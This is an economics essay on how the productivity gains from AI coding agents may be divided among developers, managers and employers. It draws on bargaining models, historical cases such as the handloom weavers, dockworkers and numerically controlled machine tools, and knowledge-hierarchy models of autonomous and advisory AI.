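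Employers can still argue that they deserve the gain because they pay for the licences, integration and training, and accept the risk that performance may get worse before it improves. Rajiv Pant, the president of the software company Flatiron, grants these points in *Who keeps the AI dividend?* (Pant, 2026) but rejects the conclusion. Firms also paid for computers and spreadsheets, he replies, yet everyone thinks an analyst who is good with Excel deserves some credit for the results. He cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which GPT-4, an early model, helped or harmed depending on whether the person knew when to use it. On tasks that suited the model, the quality of the consultants' work rose by 40%. On a task that only looked suitable, those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without AI.

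That experiment shows that skill matters, but workers who deserve a share of the gains may not get one. They can get one if another employer would pay for their skill. Yegge's example leaves out rival employers. A developer who really produced ten times as much would be a bargain for any of them at double the salary. Pant reports some signs of such competition. The accounting firm PwC found that workers with AI skills earned 56% more in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, and the labour-data company Lightcast found that job advertisements asking for AI skills offered 28% more.

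These premiums don't measure how much a worker gains by learning to use an agent. Firms that ask for AI skills may pay better in general, and some of the advertised jobs involve building AI. Rivals also have to recognize the skill before they will pay for it, and a developer's current employer sees much more of their work than a rival does. The premium could shrink as more people learn to work with agents. Competition among employers is the best reply to the fixed-salary argument, but it protects only workers who are better with the tools than most of their colleagues.

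Yegge is hopeful about developers leaving their employers. He told O'Reilly that companies "don't have an advantage anymore" over a person with good taste, a powerful graphics card and freely available models. A developer who can make a living that way doesn't need to negotiate shorter hours with an employer.

### Recording what workers know

An employer often needs a particular person because that person knows things nobody has written down. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek used this fact to argue against central planning. He wrote that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place and can't reach a planner in a usable form, so the people on the spot must decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to his argument if AI can record that knowledge and process far more of it than any manager could.

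Their model builds on the property-rights theory of the firm. Contracts can't cover everything, so people bargain again once they have done the work, and what each of them owns determines what they could do alone. Their example is the manager of a café in a chain, who learns what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The café and this knowledge are worth little without each other. Suppose the manager and the chain make 100 together, either could make 60 alone with both the café and the knowledge, and they split the surplus equally.

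| Who owns the café | Who has the knowledge | Manager's fallback | Chain's fallback | Manager gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Manager | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Chain | Manager | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Chain | Chain | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Most employees are like the manager who has the knowledge but doesn't own the café. When the chain records what the manager knows, the manager's income drops from 50 to 20, even though the café earns as much as before. The manager could move to a rival chain, which would improve the fallback in the table. But if the rival has recorded what its own managers know, it will pay less for a newcomer's experience. Recording therefore helps the employer immediately and can lower the worker's fallback later, as other firms do the same.

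Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are mainly interested in which arrangement produces the most in total. Central ownership has an advantage when decisions depend on each other, as when cafés share suppliers. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, and let α be the fraction of that effort's value in one café that the manager could realize without headquarters. With two managers, central ownership produces more whenever

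λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6. Before AI, headquarters couldn't reach this point if the managers' knowledge stayed in their heads. It also couldn't keep track of many cafés at once. In a version of the model with N similar cafés, of which headquarters can follow K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a λ above about 2.4 is enough for central ownership to win if headquarters can follow 50 of the cafés. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a λ above about 1.2 is enough. Central ownership can also win at lower values of λ in both cases.

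In the model, the two sides agree at the start on who will own what, so a manager could demand payment for handing over the knowledge, but a real employee may never get that chance. In software, the equivalent of the café manager's knowledge is knowing why some code looks odd or which customer still depends on an old feature. Developers type much of this into coding agents as instructions and corrections, which the employer can store. IPWatchdog's *AI is Raising the Stakes on Intellectual Capital and IP Rights* (2026) presents this to companies as an opportunity, because expertise used to leave for good when an employee moved to a competitor, and AI can now observe how experts make decisions and turn the patterns into something the firm owns.

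Harry Braverman, an American Marxist and former coppersmith, described a similar transfer in his 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. His main example was Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management" around 1900. Taylor wanted managers to collect what skilled workers knew, reduce it to rules, do all the planning and tell each worker exactly what to do. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. It gives managers control and saves money. A craftsman earns a craftsman's wage even for the simple parts of a job, but a firm that divides the job can pay for skill only where it needs it and hire lower-paid workers for the rest. Dividing work this way is called deskilling, and the lower-paid workers are also easier to replace.

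Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's historical example follows Braverman's pattern closely. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain installed a system that told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was now "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart went further from 1987, linking its stores by satellite so that staff at headquarters could decide what each one stocked. The four largest American retailers' market share has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is evidence that decisions moved to headquarters and sales moved to the largest retailers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't report what happened to the shop managers' pay, though they expect workers' bargaining power to weaken.

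Braverman argued that firms centralize to control labour. In Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's model, firms centralize when doing so produces more, but centralizing has a drawback that Braverman's argument doesn't emphasize. Their slides on the same paper (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, 2025) show that a person who owns nothing has less reason to learn. Suppose an hour spent studying local tastes adds $100 to what the café manager and the chain make together and $80 to what the manager could make alone. Under equal bargaining, the hour is worth $90 to a manager who owns the café and $50 to one who doesn't. Staff may therefore stop learning useful things if their employer records everything they know.

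The economist Avi Goldfarb, who discussed the paper, points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local owners. He notes that a franchise's headquarters has plenty of unwritten knowledge of its own, about marketing and supply chains for instance, while the local shop often follows a manual. If AI gives a restaurant owner the help with forecasting and stock that a chain provides, the owner may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. His argument depends on AI remaining cheap and widely available, which he expects if several companies keep competing to supply it.

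Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge could spread to the shops, but they think the advantages of coordination will usually still favour the centre. Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, predicts that chatbots will flatten any advantage that comes from knowing more than others. That would affect a senior developer and a head office alike. But general knowledge becomes more public than knowledge about a particular firm, because anyone can ask a chatbot how to plan inventory or fix a common bug, while a firm can keep its own recordings private. Employees would then lose control of what they know about the firm, and the general business knowledge they gain would be available to everyone else too.

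A developer who leaves still has to find customers, unlike Goldfarb's independent restaurant owner, who already has a restaurant. If the developer can find them, as may be possible in a small specialist market, having recorded the developer's knowledge doesn't protect the employer much. Rare problems also give experienced staff some protection. AI learns most easily from situations that occur often, so a record of ten years' routine repairs may be little use when an old payment system fails in a new way.

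### Who decides how a firm uses AI

Owners rarely decide in person which tasks AI will take over. Senior employees do, and Keum and Wang (2026) of Columbia Business School argue that these employees choose uses that benefit themselves. *Positional Technology*, their paper, defines its title term as a technology whose opportunities and threats depend on a person's place in the hierarchy as well as on their tasks. A senior developer and a junior one may have the same AI agent, but the senior developer has more say over whether it assists or replaces the junior one.

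Keum and Wang expect senior people to gain whether AI replaces their subordinates or makes them faster, because they end up running a cheaper or more productive department, and their evaluations and pay tend to reflect that. Junior staff gain only if AI improves their work and the firm shares the proceeds, and Keum and Wang think it unlikely that both will happen. They add that junior tasks are usually more structured and so easier to automate. They also cite executives who have told employees to train the AI agents meant to replace them.

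To look for this divide, Keum and Wang analysed about 12 million anonymous reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff list the pros and cons of their workplace. The reviews covered more than 770,000 American employers between 2008 and 2026. The data company Revelio Labs sorts reviewers' job titles into seven levels, from entry-level staff to senior executives. The researchers counted mentions of 34 AI-related terms and used language models to classify the tone and subject of the sentences containing them. In their strictest test, they compared people in the same occupation at the same firm in the same year, so that differences couldn't arise merely because some firms or professions use more AI.

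Senior employees mentioned AI more. Across all firms, one step up the hierarchy was associated with an increase in mentions equal to 45% to 116% of the average. The difference was about half as large between people within the same firm, and it stayed about that size in the strictest test. The link with seniority was more than twice as strong for mentions among the pros as for those among the cons. Senior staff tended to connect AI with strategy and innovation, while junior staff complained about its effect on their careers and relations with colleagues.

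People who mentioned AI also gave their employers lower ratings for leadership, career opportunities and pay, but this gap narrowed or reversed among more senior employees. Separately, Keum and Wang compared how often a firm's executives had mentioned AI over three years with the ratings from everyone below them. Where executives mentioned AI more, other staff rated the leadership and culture lower, but their ratings of pay were not significantly different.

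This evidence concerns what people write about AI, and only 0.91% of the reviews in 2026 mentioned it. The study has no data on who received money from a productivity gain. People also choose whether to post a review, though Keum and Wang found no shift in the seniority of reviewers as AI spread. They acknowledge that senior and junior people with the same occupation may do different work, which could explain part of the result without any self-interested decisions. Among former employees the pattern reversed, with seniority more strongly linked to mentions of AI among the cons. Keum and Wang don't explain this exception, but it is consistent with some senior people having lost out as well.

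Experiments on individual tasks are a more direct challenge because they usually find that AI helps less experienced workers most, as it did the customer-service novices Autor described. If juniors gain the most skill, they should be able to ask for more money. Keum and Wang answer that a junior may well become much more productive, but senior people decide whether this leads to a raise or a higher target.

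Competition also limits that power. A manager who raises targets but not pay will lose good juniors to firms that offer more, provided other firms are hiring juniors. If many firms replace beginners with agents, a junior developer has few offers to bargain with, while an experienced colleague who can supervise the agents has several. The two could then get very different shares of the gain, even though they use the same tools.

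## The case that unions and law decide, and the history behind it

A junior developer with few other offers can get little by bargaining alone. Unions and labour law can raise what such a worker earns without any change in the technology. Some writers believe that technology determines the size of a productivity gain but unions and law determine who gets it, and that this explains why workers shared in some past gains and missed out on others. In the bargaining formula, a union can raise b, the worker's share of the surplus. It can also lower r, the employer's fallback, because replacing a whole workforce is much harder than replacing one person.

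### Baker and the postwar boom

The American economist Dean Baker doubts that AI will cause a productivity boom. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (2026), he argues that sharing the gains from one would be the easy part, because the United States has done it before. Between 1947 and 1973, productivity grew by about 3% a year, which more than doubled what an hour of work produced. There was no mass unemployment, and wages and living standards rose quickly for most people. Baker gives most of the credit to unions. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to one in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with about 6% now.

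Baker blames the decline in union membership on law. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let states ban contracts that require everyone a union represents to help pay its costs. Employers who fire the leaders of an organizing drive face trivial penalties, and many new unions never get a first contract because the company stalls. Canada has a similar economy and culture, but its union membership has fallen far less. Baker would copy Canada's use of arbitration to settle a first contract when negotiations fail.

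The Canadian comparison is his best evidence, since Canadian firms could buy the same machines as American ones. The postwar boom shows that fast productivity growth can go together with widely shared gains, but it is weaker evidence because American industry also faced little foreign competition at the time, which left employers with more to share. Taft-Hartley became law at the start of the boom, so if it broke the unions, the effect was gradual.

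Baker also wants a higher minimum wage. In *On the Money* (2026), a second version of the argument, he writes that the federal minimum would be nearly $28 an hour instead of $7.25 if it had kept pace with productivity after 1968. That is more than the median American wage, so the effect of such a minimum on employment is hard to predict from past increases. It would hardly affect most developers, who already earn more.

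His proposal for a shorter working week matters more to developers. If productivity rises by a quarter, people can produce in 32 hours what used to take 40. But a law that only shortens the week would cut weekly pay by a fifth unless hourly pay rose by a quarter, and workers would still need the power to win that raise. A legal limit would at least help developers who stay late because each is afraid to go home first. But it would have to cover them, and American overtime law currently exempts most well-paid programmers.

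### Choosing the technology

Baker takes the machines as given and asks how to divide what they produce. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who also argued for pro-worker AI with David Autor, think workers' share depends partly on what kind of machines are built. They make this case in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* and again in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). They reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that raising output per worker always raises wages.

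Their objection depends on the difference between what the average worker produces and what one more worker would add. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day and an eleventh would add 8. New machines raise the ten weavers' output to 200 yards, but the machines do most of the weaving, and an eleventh would now add only 5. Average output has doubled, but the most an employer would pay for another weaver has dropped from the value of 8 yards to that of 5.

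Wages can recover if cheaper cloth sells so well that factories need more people for the tasks machines can't do. Acemoglu and Johnson think technology that creates new tasks matters more. In the second half of the nineteenth century, British railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. By then more men could vote and unions could negotiate. Acemoglu and Johnson consider this power necessary too, because workers without it may get little even from technology that makes them more useful.

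They describe the direction of technology as a choice that depends on costs and on who has power. Companies can use AI to give staff better information for solving problems, or to replace and monitor them. This goes further than Baker's position. If AI lets an employer produce almost as much without its workers as with them, there is little surplus to share, and a union that wins half of it gains little. Workers therefore need some influence over which systems their employers develop and buy.

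### Handloom weavers and the decades of flat wages

Machines first made British handloom weavers prosperous, then ruined them. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795, and the cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers. Weavers worked at home, and between about 1780 and 1800 they could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Many spinners who lost their work to machines took up weaving, which was easy to learn and needed little equipment. Britain had 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820.

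Weavers' average weekly earnings then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. In 1835 a parliamentary committee worked out how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income could buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds in weight around 1800 to 103 in 1818–25.

The power loom gave employers an alternative to weavers working at home. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to 15 times as much as a home weaver. The weavers had few good alternatives. Cotton factories paid about 120 pence a week throughout these years, but in 1820 they employed only about 11,000 people in weaving. Factory owners agreed not to hire people who had left another local employer, while the law barred workers from bargaining together. Fewer than one man in ten could vote. In August 1819 some 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand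 political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

Weavers who did find factory work also suffered losses that wages don't measure, because at home they had decided when to work and eat, and families had worked together. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that they resisted the factories until poverty left them no choice. The weavers' distress probably influenced David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics. He told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, and in 1821 he published a chapter explaining why he had changed his mind.

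The timing suggests that power looms were only part of the reason handloom weavers' earnings fell. In 1820 Britain had about 14,150 power looms, one for every 17 handloom weavers, and weekly earnings had by then fallen by 59%. The number of power looms reached 100,000 by 1833. Much of the early fall probably came from overcrowding, because anyone could enter the trade and few could afford to leave it. A union would have had to bargain with employers and also limit the number of weavers, which would have been hard when people could learn the work at home.

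The economic historian Robert Allen found in *Engels' pause* (2009) that wages in general also lagged behind output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while the average real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described workers' poverty amid growing wealth. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

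Allen explains both the pause and its end without unions. New technology made it profitable to use more machines and buildings than the country had, so their owners earned more. The annual return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Allen's model assumes that people save out of income from property, rather than saving a fixed share of all income as in a standard growth model, so higher profits pay for more investment. Eventually there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

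If Allen is right, the pause would have ended even if workers had gained no political power. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the improvement to new tasks, wider voting rights and stronger unions. Investment, new tasks and workers' power all grew in the middle and later decades of the century, so national averages can't show how much each contributed.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Nicholas Crafts doubts that there was much of a pause to explain. Using newer data, he found that output per worker rose by 15.9% and real earnings by 11.6% between 1770 and 1820. On these figures, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. The gap between wages and productivity widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850.

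Part of the disagreement is about which prices to measure wages against. A mill that pays a worker 120 pence a week and sells cloth at 12 pence a yard must sell 10 yards to cover the wage. If the price of cloth halves, the mill must sell 20 yards to cover the same wage, but the worker can't buy any more bread. Crafts found that wages measured against the prices of what Britain produced kept up with output over the long run. He estimates that workers received 55.8% of national income in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that their share fell to 44.4%.

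Buyers of cotton, many of them abroad, therefore got much of the gain through lower prices. Profits rose in Crafts's estimates too, from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but at the expense of landlords. Another economic historian, Gregory Clark, is more optimistic and estimates that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. Allen rejects Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer it.

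These estimates are consistent with the weavers' losses, because workers' share of national income can hold steady while people in one large trade lose most of their pay. The same could happen to developers.

### Machine tools and who programs them

A better test of whether people choose a technology's direction comes from American metalworking. Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, argues that managers there chose one form of automation over another partly to weaken skilled workers. Machine tools such as lathes cut metal into parts, and until the 1940s a skilled machinist usually controlled them by hand. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate them. With record-playback, a machinist made one part while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the tape then controlled the machine to make copies. With numerical control, a programmer in an office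 turned the drawing into coded instructions, and in theory the machinist only had to load the metal and press buttons.

General Electric developed a record-playback system in 1946–47, around the time of the biggest strike in its history, but never really marketed it. David Noble thinks managers disliked it because machinists would still have done the programming. One visitor to a demonstration asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A senior engineer who worked on both record-playback and numerical control told Noble that with numerical control, management no longer depended on the operator.

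Record-playback might have protected machinists less than Noble suggests. The employer would have owned the tapes, just as the café chain in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example owned the manager's recorded knowledge. The machinist's skill would have stayed valuable only while the shop needed new parts.

Managers also had technical reasons for their choice. The US Air Force needed aircraft parts too complex for record-playback, as Noble acknowledges. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959 and paid for more than 100 of the machines. Because the Air Force was paying, manufacturers had little reason to make them cheap enough for small workshops.

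With government support, Japanese companies designed cheaper and less precise computerized tools for small manufacturers, and by 1981 they supplied more than 60% of the world market for computerized lathes. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) describes this history, which supports the claim that a machine's design depends on what the people paying for it want.

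Numerical control gave managers less power than they expected. Tools wore down and programs contained errors, so companies still needed skilled operators to step in. Operators also used the speed controls to slow the work, often to 70% or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%.

Unions also affected who controlled the machines. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators edit programs and often locked the controls. A state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, had similar machines, products and staff numbers, but its operators edited programs routinely. The Norwegian union had hired the national computing centre to study the technology and won the right to take part in decisions about it. It also appointed a "data shop steward" to examine each new system, including for features that monitored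 individual workers. Noble's comparison covers only two factories and concerns control over the work more than pay, but it shows how differently employers can use the same technology.

Critics said Noble generalized too much from the aircraft industry. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a firm in the industry, wrote that experienced machinists in small workshops controlled the programming as well as the cutting, which made their work more skilled. He estimated that such workshops had about 90% of the machines. The journalist James Fallows replied by citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines, though the smallest shops' share was growing. Labour historians also objected. An obituary, *David F. Noble* (2011), quotes David Brody's complaint that Noble's later book on the subject was dogmatic. Merritt Roe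 Smith admired the book but thought it neglected economic explanations.

Boustan and colleagues measured the effects across whole industries, estimating each industry's exposure to computerized tools from the kinds of machine it used in 1958 and how quickly foreign manufacturers computerized each kind. An increase of 10 percentage points in exposure went with about 9% higher productivity, 11% fewer production jobs and a fall of 1.6 percentage points in labour's share of the industry's output. Most of the job losses were among non-union workers, because unionized firms either adopted the machines more slowly or cut jobs more gradually. In areas that depended on these industries, other kinds of manufacturing, shops and wholesalers hired enough men to offset the lost metalworking jobs, an alternative that few handloom weavers had.

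### Dockworkers and typesetters

Some unions have made employers pay for permission to automate. In 1960 dockworkers on the American West Coast still moved most cargo piece by piece, under rules that fixed the size of each work gang and limited the weight of each load. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union could enforce these rules because it ran the hiring halls jointly with employers, and shipping lines lost money every day a ship sat idle. The union's president, Harry Bridges, decided it could not keep machines out forever and should sell its consent while employers still needed it.

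Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, employers could introduce machines and drop many of the old rules. In return, they paid $29 million into a fund over five and a half years. Fully registered dockworkers got a promise of no layoffs, a guaranteed income if machines reduced their hours, and up to $7,920 on retirement. Newer, partially registered men had no share in the fund. Cargo grew so fast in the 1960s that the income guarantee went unused. Containers later eliminated most of the handling work, and disputes over who would do the rest contributed to a strike of more than four months in 1971–72. Far fewer dockworkers remained, but they were among the highest-paid manual workers in the country.

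The value of a union's consent depends on what the employer could do without it. Suppose a machine saves $10 million a year, and a union can block it completely. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the workers get $5 million. If the employer could install the machine anyway and still save $9 million after the cost of a strike, the two sides would have only $1 million to bargain over, and the workers would get $500,000. Bridges made his agreement before containers had transformed the ports, when employers still needed his members to move most cargo.

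New York's newspaper typesetters made their deal later. They set each line of type in metal, and computers threatened to eliminate the job by sending text from a journalist's keyboard almost directly to the page. Their union was strong because a newspaper can't sell a missed edition the next day. The typesetters struck for 114 days in 1962–63, partly over automation. The strike hurt the newspapers, several of which closed over the next few years.

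In 1974 the typesetters' leader, Bertram Powers, signed an eleven-year contract with The New York Times and the Daily News. It let the publishers automate as they wished and let their existing typesetters keep their jobs until they retired. The Times set its last pages in metal in 1978. Those typesetters did well from the contract, but the newspapers didn't have to replace the ones who left, and the trade disappeared.

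These two unions differed in how many occupations they covered, which may affect whether a union accepts new machines. Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, found that unions covering many occupations in an industry cautiously embraced automation, while those representing a single craft opposed it more militantly. A broad union can weigh one group's losses against another's gains, but the typesetters' union had little to offer its members if typesetting ended.

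Both agreements protected existing workers better than newcomers. Huetsch found a similar pattern among American workers in routine manual jobs since 1980. In places with stronger unions, employment and wages fell more for young people entering these jobs than for older workers.

### American pay and productivity after 1973

The economy that Baker admires changed in the 1970s. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute calculated in 2015 that productivity had risen by 72.2% since 1973, while the median worker's hourly pay, including benefits, had risen by 8.7%. *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, discusses whether the United States was repeating the experience of early industrial Britain.

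Economists disagree about how much of this gap comes from measurement. Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, argued in 2008 that pay had almost kept up with productivity. He found that productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1970 and 2006, and pay by 1.7%. Like Bivens and Mishel, he counted benefits such as health insurance, but he used average pay instead of the median. He also adjusted pay for the prices of what businesses sell, which rose more slowly than the prices of what households buy. Crafts made the same adjustment for industrial Britain.

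The choice between average and median pay matters a great deal when high earners' pay grows faster than everyone else's. If five people earn $10, $15, $20, $25 and $30 an hour, both the average and the median are $20. If the top wage then rises to $80, the average becomes $30 and the median stays at $20. Feldstein's figures include chief executives' salaries as pay. He was asking whether firms pay out less of what they produce, and the answer is of little use in judging whether a typical employee shares in the gain.

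Bivens and Mishel attributed more than two-thirds of the gap since 1973 to inequality among employees and labour's falling share of income. Most of the rest came from the difference between consumer and business prices. That difference matters to workers, who pay consumer prices, but it doesn't mean that employers kept the money.

Pay may still respond to productivity while other forces hold it down. In 2017 Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found that, since 1973, an extra percentage point of productivity growth came with 0.7 to 1 extra point of growth in median pay. Productivity growth also slowed. If productivity had kept growing at the 3% a year that Baker gives for the postwar period, it would have more than tripled between 1973 and 2014. The slowdown therefore probably cost the typical worker at least as much as the change in how the country divided its gains.

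Acemoglu and Johnson see automation as a major reason for the division. Office software and industrial machinery gave employers alternatives to clerks and production workers, many of whom saw their real pay fall. Union membership was shrinking in the same decades, so many of these workers had nobody to bargain for them when their employers gained these alternatives. We can't tell from the American figures alone how much each change contributed.

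### Whether developers could make such a deal

Employers needed the cooperation of the dockworkers and typesetters, who could stop a port or a newspaper from working, and neither business could quickly move elsewhere. The workers also made their deals before employers had learned to manage without them. The promises covered a limited number of people, so employers could estimate the cost, and the savings from automation were large enough to pay for it.

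Few developers have that kind of collective power, because they have rarely organized. A company doesn't need their permission to subscribe to a coding agent, and it can move much of the work to another country. If its developers go on strike, the software they have already written will usually keep running for a while. As agents improve, the developers' consent will also matter less to the company.

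Like the machinists who corrected faulty programs, developers who maintain critical systems have knowledge that their employer still needs. But that knowledge mostly helps the person who has it. Developers would have to bargain together to get anything for their colleagues.

The Norwegian machinists' approach might suit software better than the dockworkers', since it gave workers a say in new systems before managers introduced them. Developers could use a similar right to negotiate over whether an agent records their corrections or who reviews its code. They would still need a union or a law to enforce it. A deal that protected only current staff would do little for beginners, because a company could keep a promise never to lay off its developers and still stop hiring junior ones, much as the newspapers let their typesetters retire without replacing them.

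## Whether AI removes managers, and who gains when it does

A company that stops hiring junior developers also needs fewer people to supervise them. If AI agents can also check work, track progress and answer questions, it may need even fewer managers. A large company spends far more on its middle managers combined than on its chief executive, so cutting their jobs would free much more money for somebody else than cutting the chief executive's pay. How many managers a company can cut depends on what it needs them for.

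### Managers as problem solvers

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano described firms as knowledge hierarchies, an idea other economists still build on. Most of the problems a firm meets are routine and a few are hard. Training everyone to solve the hard ones would be wasteful, so workers deal with what they can and pass the exceptions up to someone who knows more. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his own job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

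This arrangement makes sense only if the expert's knowledge is hard to write down, because otherwise workers could look up the answer. The expert has to spend time on each problem to find out whether they can solve it.

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version of the model. Let z be the share of problems a worker can solve alone. Let h be the time an expert spends on one request for help, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. One expert can then support n workers:

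n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

Suppose workers can solve 80% of their problems and pass the rest to an expert, who spends half as long on each as a worker spends on a problem. Ten workers with one problem each then pass up two, which fills the expert's time exactly. If the expert can solve 95% of all problems, the team solves 9.5 out of ten. If all eleven people worked alone, they would solve only 8.95 out of eleven. The firm gains because the expert spends no time on routine work.

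In this model, n is the expert's span of control, the number of people one manager supervises directly. AI can widen it by helping workers solve more problems themselves or by reducing the time each request takes. AI can also do the workers' job or the expert's, which makes the effect on people harder to predict.

### AI that does the work and AI that only advises

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to the model and compare autonomous AI, which can take on problems itself as well as advise people, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. They also distinguish basic AI, with about the knowledge of someone who was a worker before AI arrived, from advanced AI, with about the knowledge of someone who was an expert.

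Their illustrations assume that people's knowledge is spread evenly, from those who can solve no problems to those who can solve all of them, and that h is one half. Basic AI solves 42.5% of problems and advanced AI solves 85%. If a solved problem is worth $100, their equations imply the following earnings for the time it takes to attempt one problem.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person | Average |
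|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $36 | $158 | $69 |
| Basic AI, advice only | $43 | $156 | $70 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | $27 | $200 | $76 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | $85 | $124 | $87 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | $43 | $200 | $71 |

Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, because they can hand routine work to cheap agents and spend their own time on the exceptions. When the AI is basic, the least knowledgeable people lose, both because agents compete with them for routine work and because the best experts stop helping them and supervise agents instead. When the AI is advanced, the least knowledgeable gain a little, because it can help them with problems they couldn't solve. People who know about as much as the AI always lose.

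AI that only advises mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people. It doesn't compete with them for work, and its advice is cheap because the computing power has no other use. The most knowledgeable people earn less than they would with autonomous AI. In both of these examples, they also earn less than they did before AI, because they sold advice.

Total output is always higher when AI is autonomous, because some computing power sits idle when AI may only advise. But the owners of that computing power collect part of the larger output. An advanced agent working alone produces $85 on average, so anyone who wants its advice has to pay its owner $85 for its time. As a result, the average person earns $71 when advanced AI is autonomous and $87 when it only advises. With basic AI, the average person earns more when the AI is autonomous.

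AI can increase or reduce the number of human experts. Basic autonomous AI makes routine work cheaper, which increases the demand for people to handle exceptions, so the best routine workers move into expert roles. Advanced autonomous AI makes expertise cheaper and pushes the weakest experts back into routine work. A company that adopts basic AI might therefore have more people in senior roles, though many of them would be supervising software.

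Today's coding agents resemble autonomous AI because they take an instruction and return a working program. Ide and Talamàs give GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, as an example of AI that advises. Whether an agent counts as basic or advanced depends on who uses it. An agent that handles well-specified tasks but misses the project's conventions is close to a junior developer on an experienced team, so the model predicts gains for senior developers and losses for beginners. The same agent is an expert to an accountant who has never programmed. Ide and Talamàs similarly argue that an AI that is basic in a rich economy may be advanced in a poor one.

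This distinction helps explain why experiments so often find that AI helps novices most. The customer-service novices Autor described had an assistant that advised them by suggesting replies. Those results may not carry over to agents that could answer customers themselves. Evidence for the autonomous case is thinner. Ide and Talamàs cite research showing that junior analysts at investment banks have grown more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that once involved the juniors. They also cite a study of job advertisements which found that, after ChatGPT's release, openings for entry-level office work fell and openings for executives rose.

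The model leaves out several things that affect who gains. Competition leaves its firms with no profit, so shareholders gain nothing except as owners of computing power. In the model, everyone has a job because there is always more work than people and machines can do. When Ide and Talamàs drop that assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The most knowledgeable also lose if the AI can solve every problem. Experts in the model have knowledge but no power over anyone, so they resemble senior engineers more than heads of department.

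It also assumes that agents detect their own failures, whereas real ones often return a wrong answer that looks right. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds such errors, and the time people spend catching them, to Garicano's model. In all four ways of using AI it considers, the span of control shrinks at first and widens only once the AI is good enough. When AI does the workers' tasks, for instance, the firm soon needs fewer workers but about as many experts. Xu and colleagues warn that a company that removes senior people early may have nobody to check the results. Their findings are also theoretical, and they don't establish how good the AI must be before the span widens.

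### What a wider span does to the chain of command

Moderately increasing the span of control removes a surprising number of managers. If a company has 10,000 workers and each manager supervises six people, it needs 1,667 managers for the workers, 278 to manage those managers, and so on up to one person at the top. If each manager supervises twelve people, the number of managers falls much faster from one layer to the next.

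| Layer | Managers when each supervises 6 | Managers when each supervises 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First, above the workers | 1,667 | 834 |
| Second | 278 | 70 |
| Third | 47 | 6 |
| Fourth | 8 | 1 |
| Fifth | 2 | none |
| Sixth | 1 | none |
| Total | 2,003 | 911 |

Doubling the span cuts the layers from six to four and the number of managers by more than half. A workforce of N with a span of S has roughly N/(S − 1) managers, which gives 2,000 before the doubling and 909 after. About three-quarters of the lost posts are in the lowest layer, so "flattening" a company mostly means having fewer team leaders, each with a bigger team.

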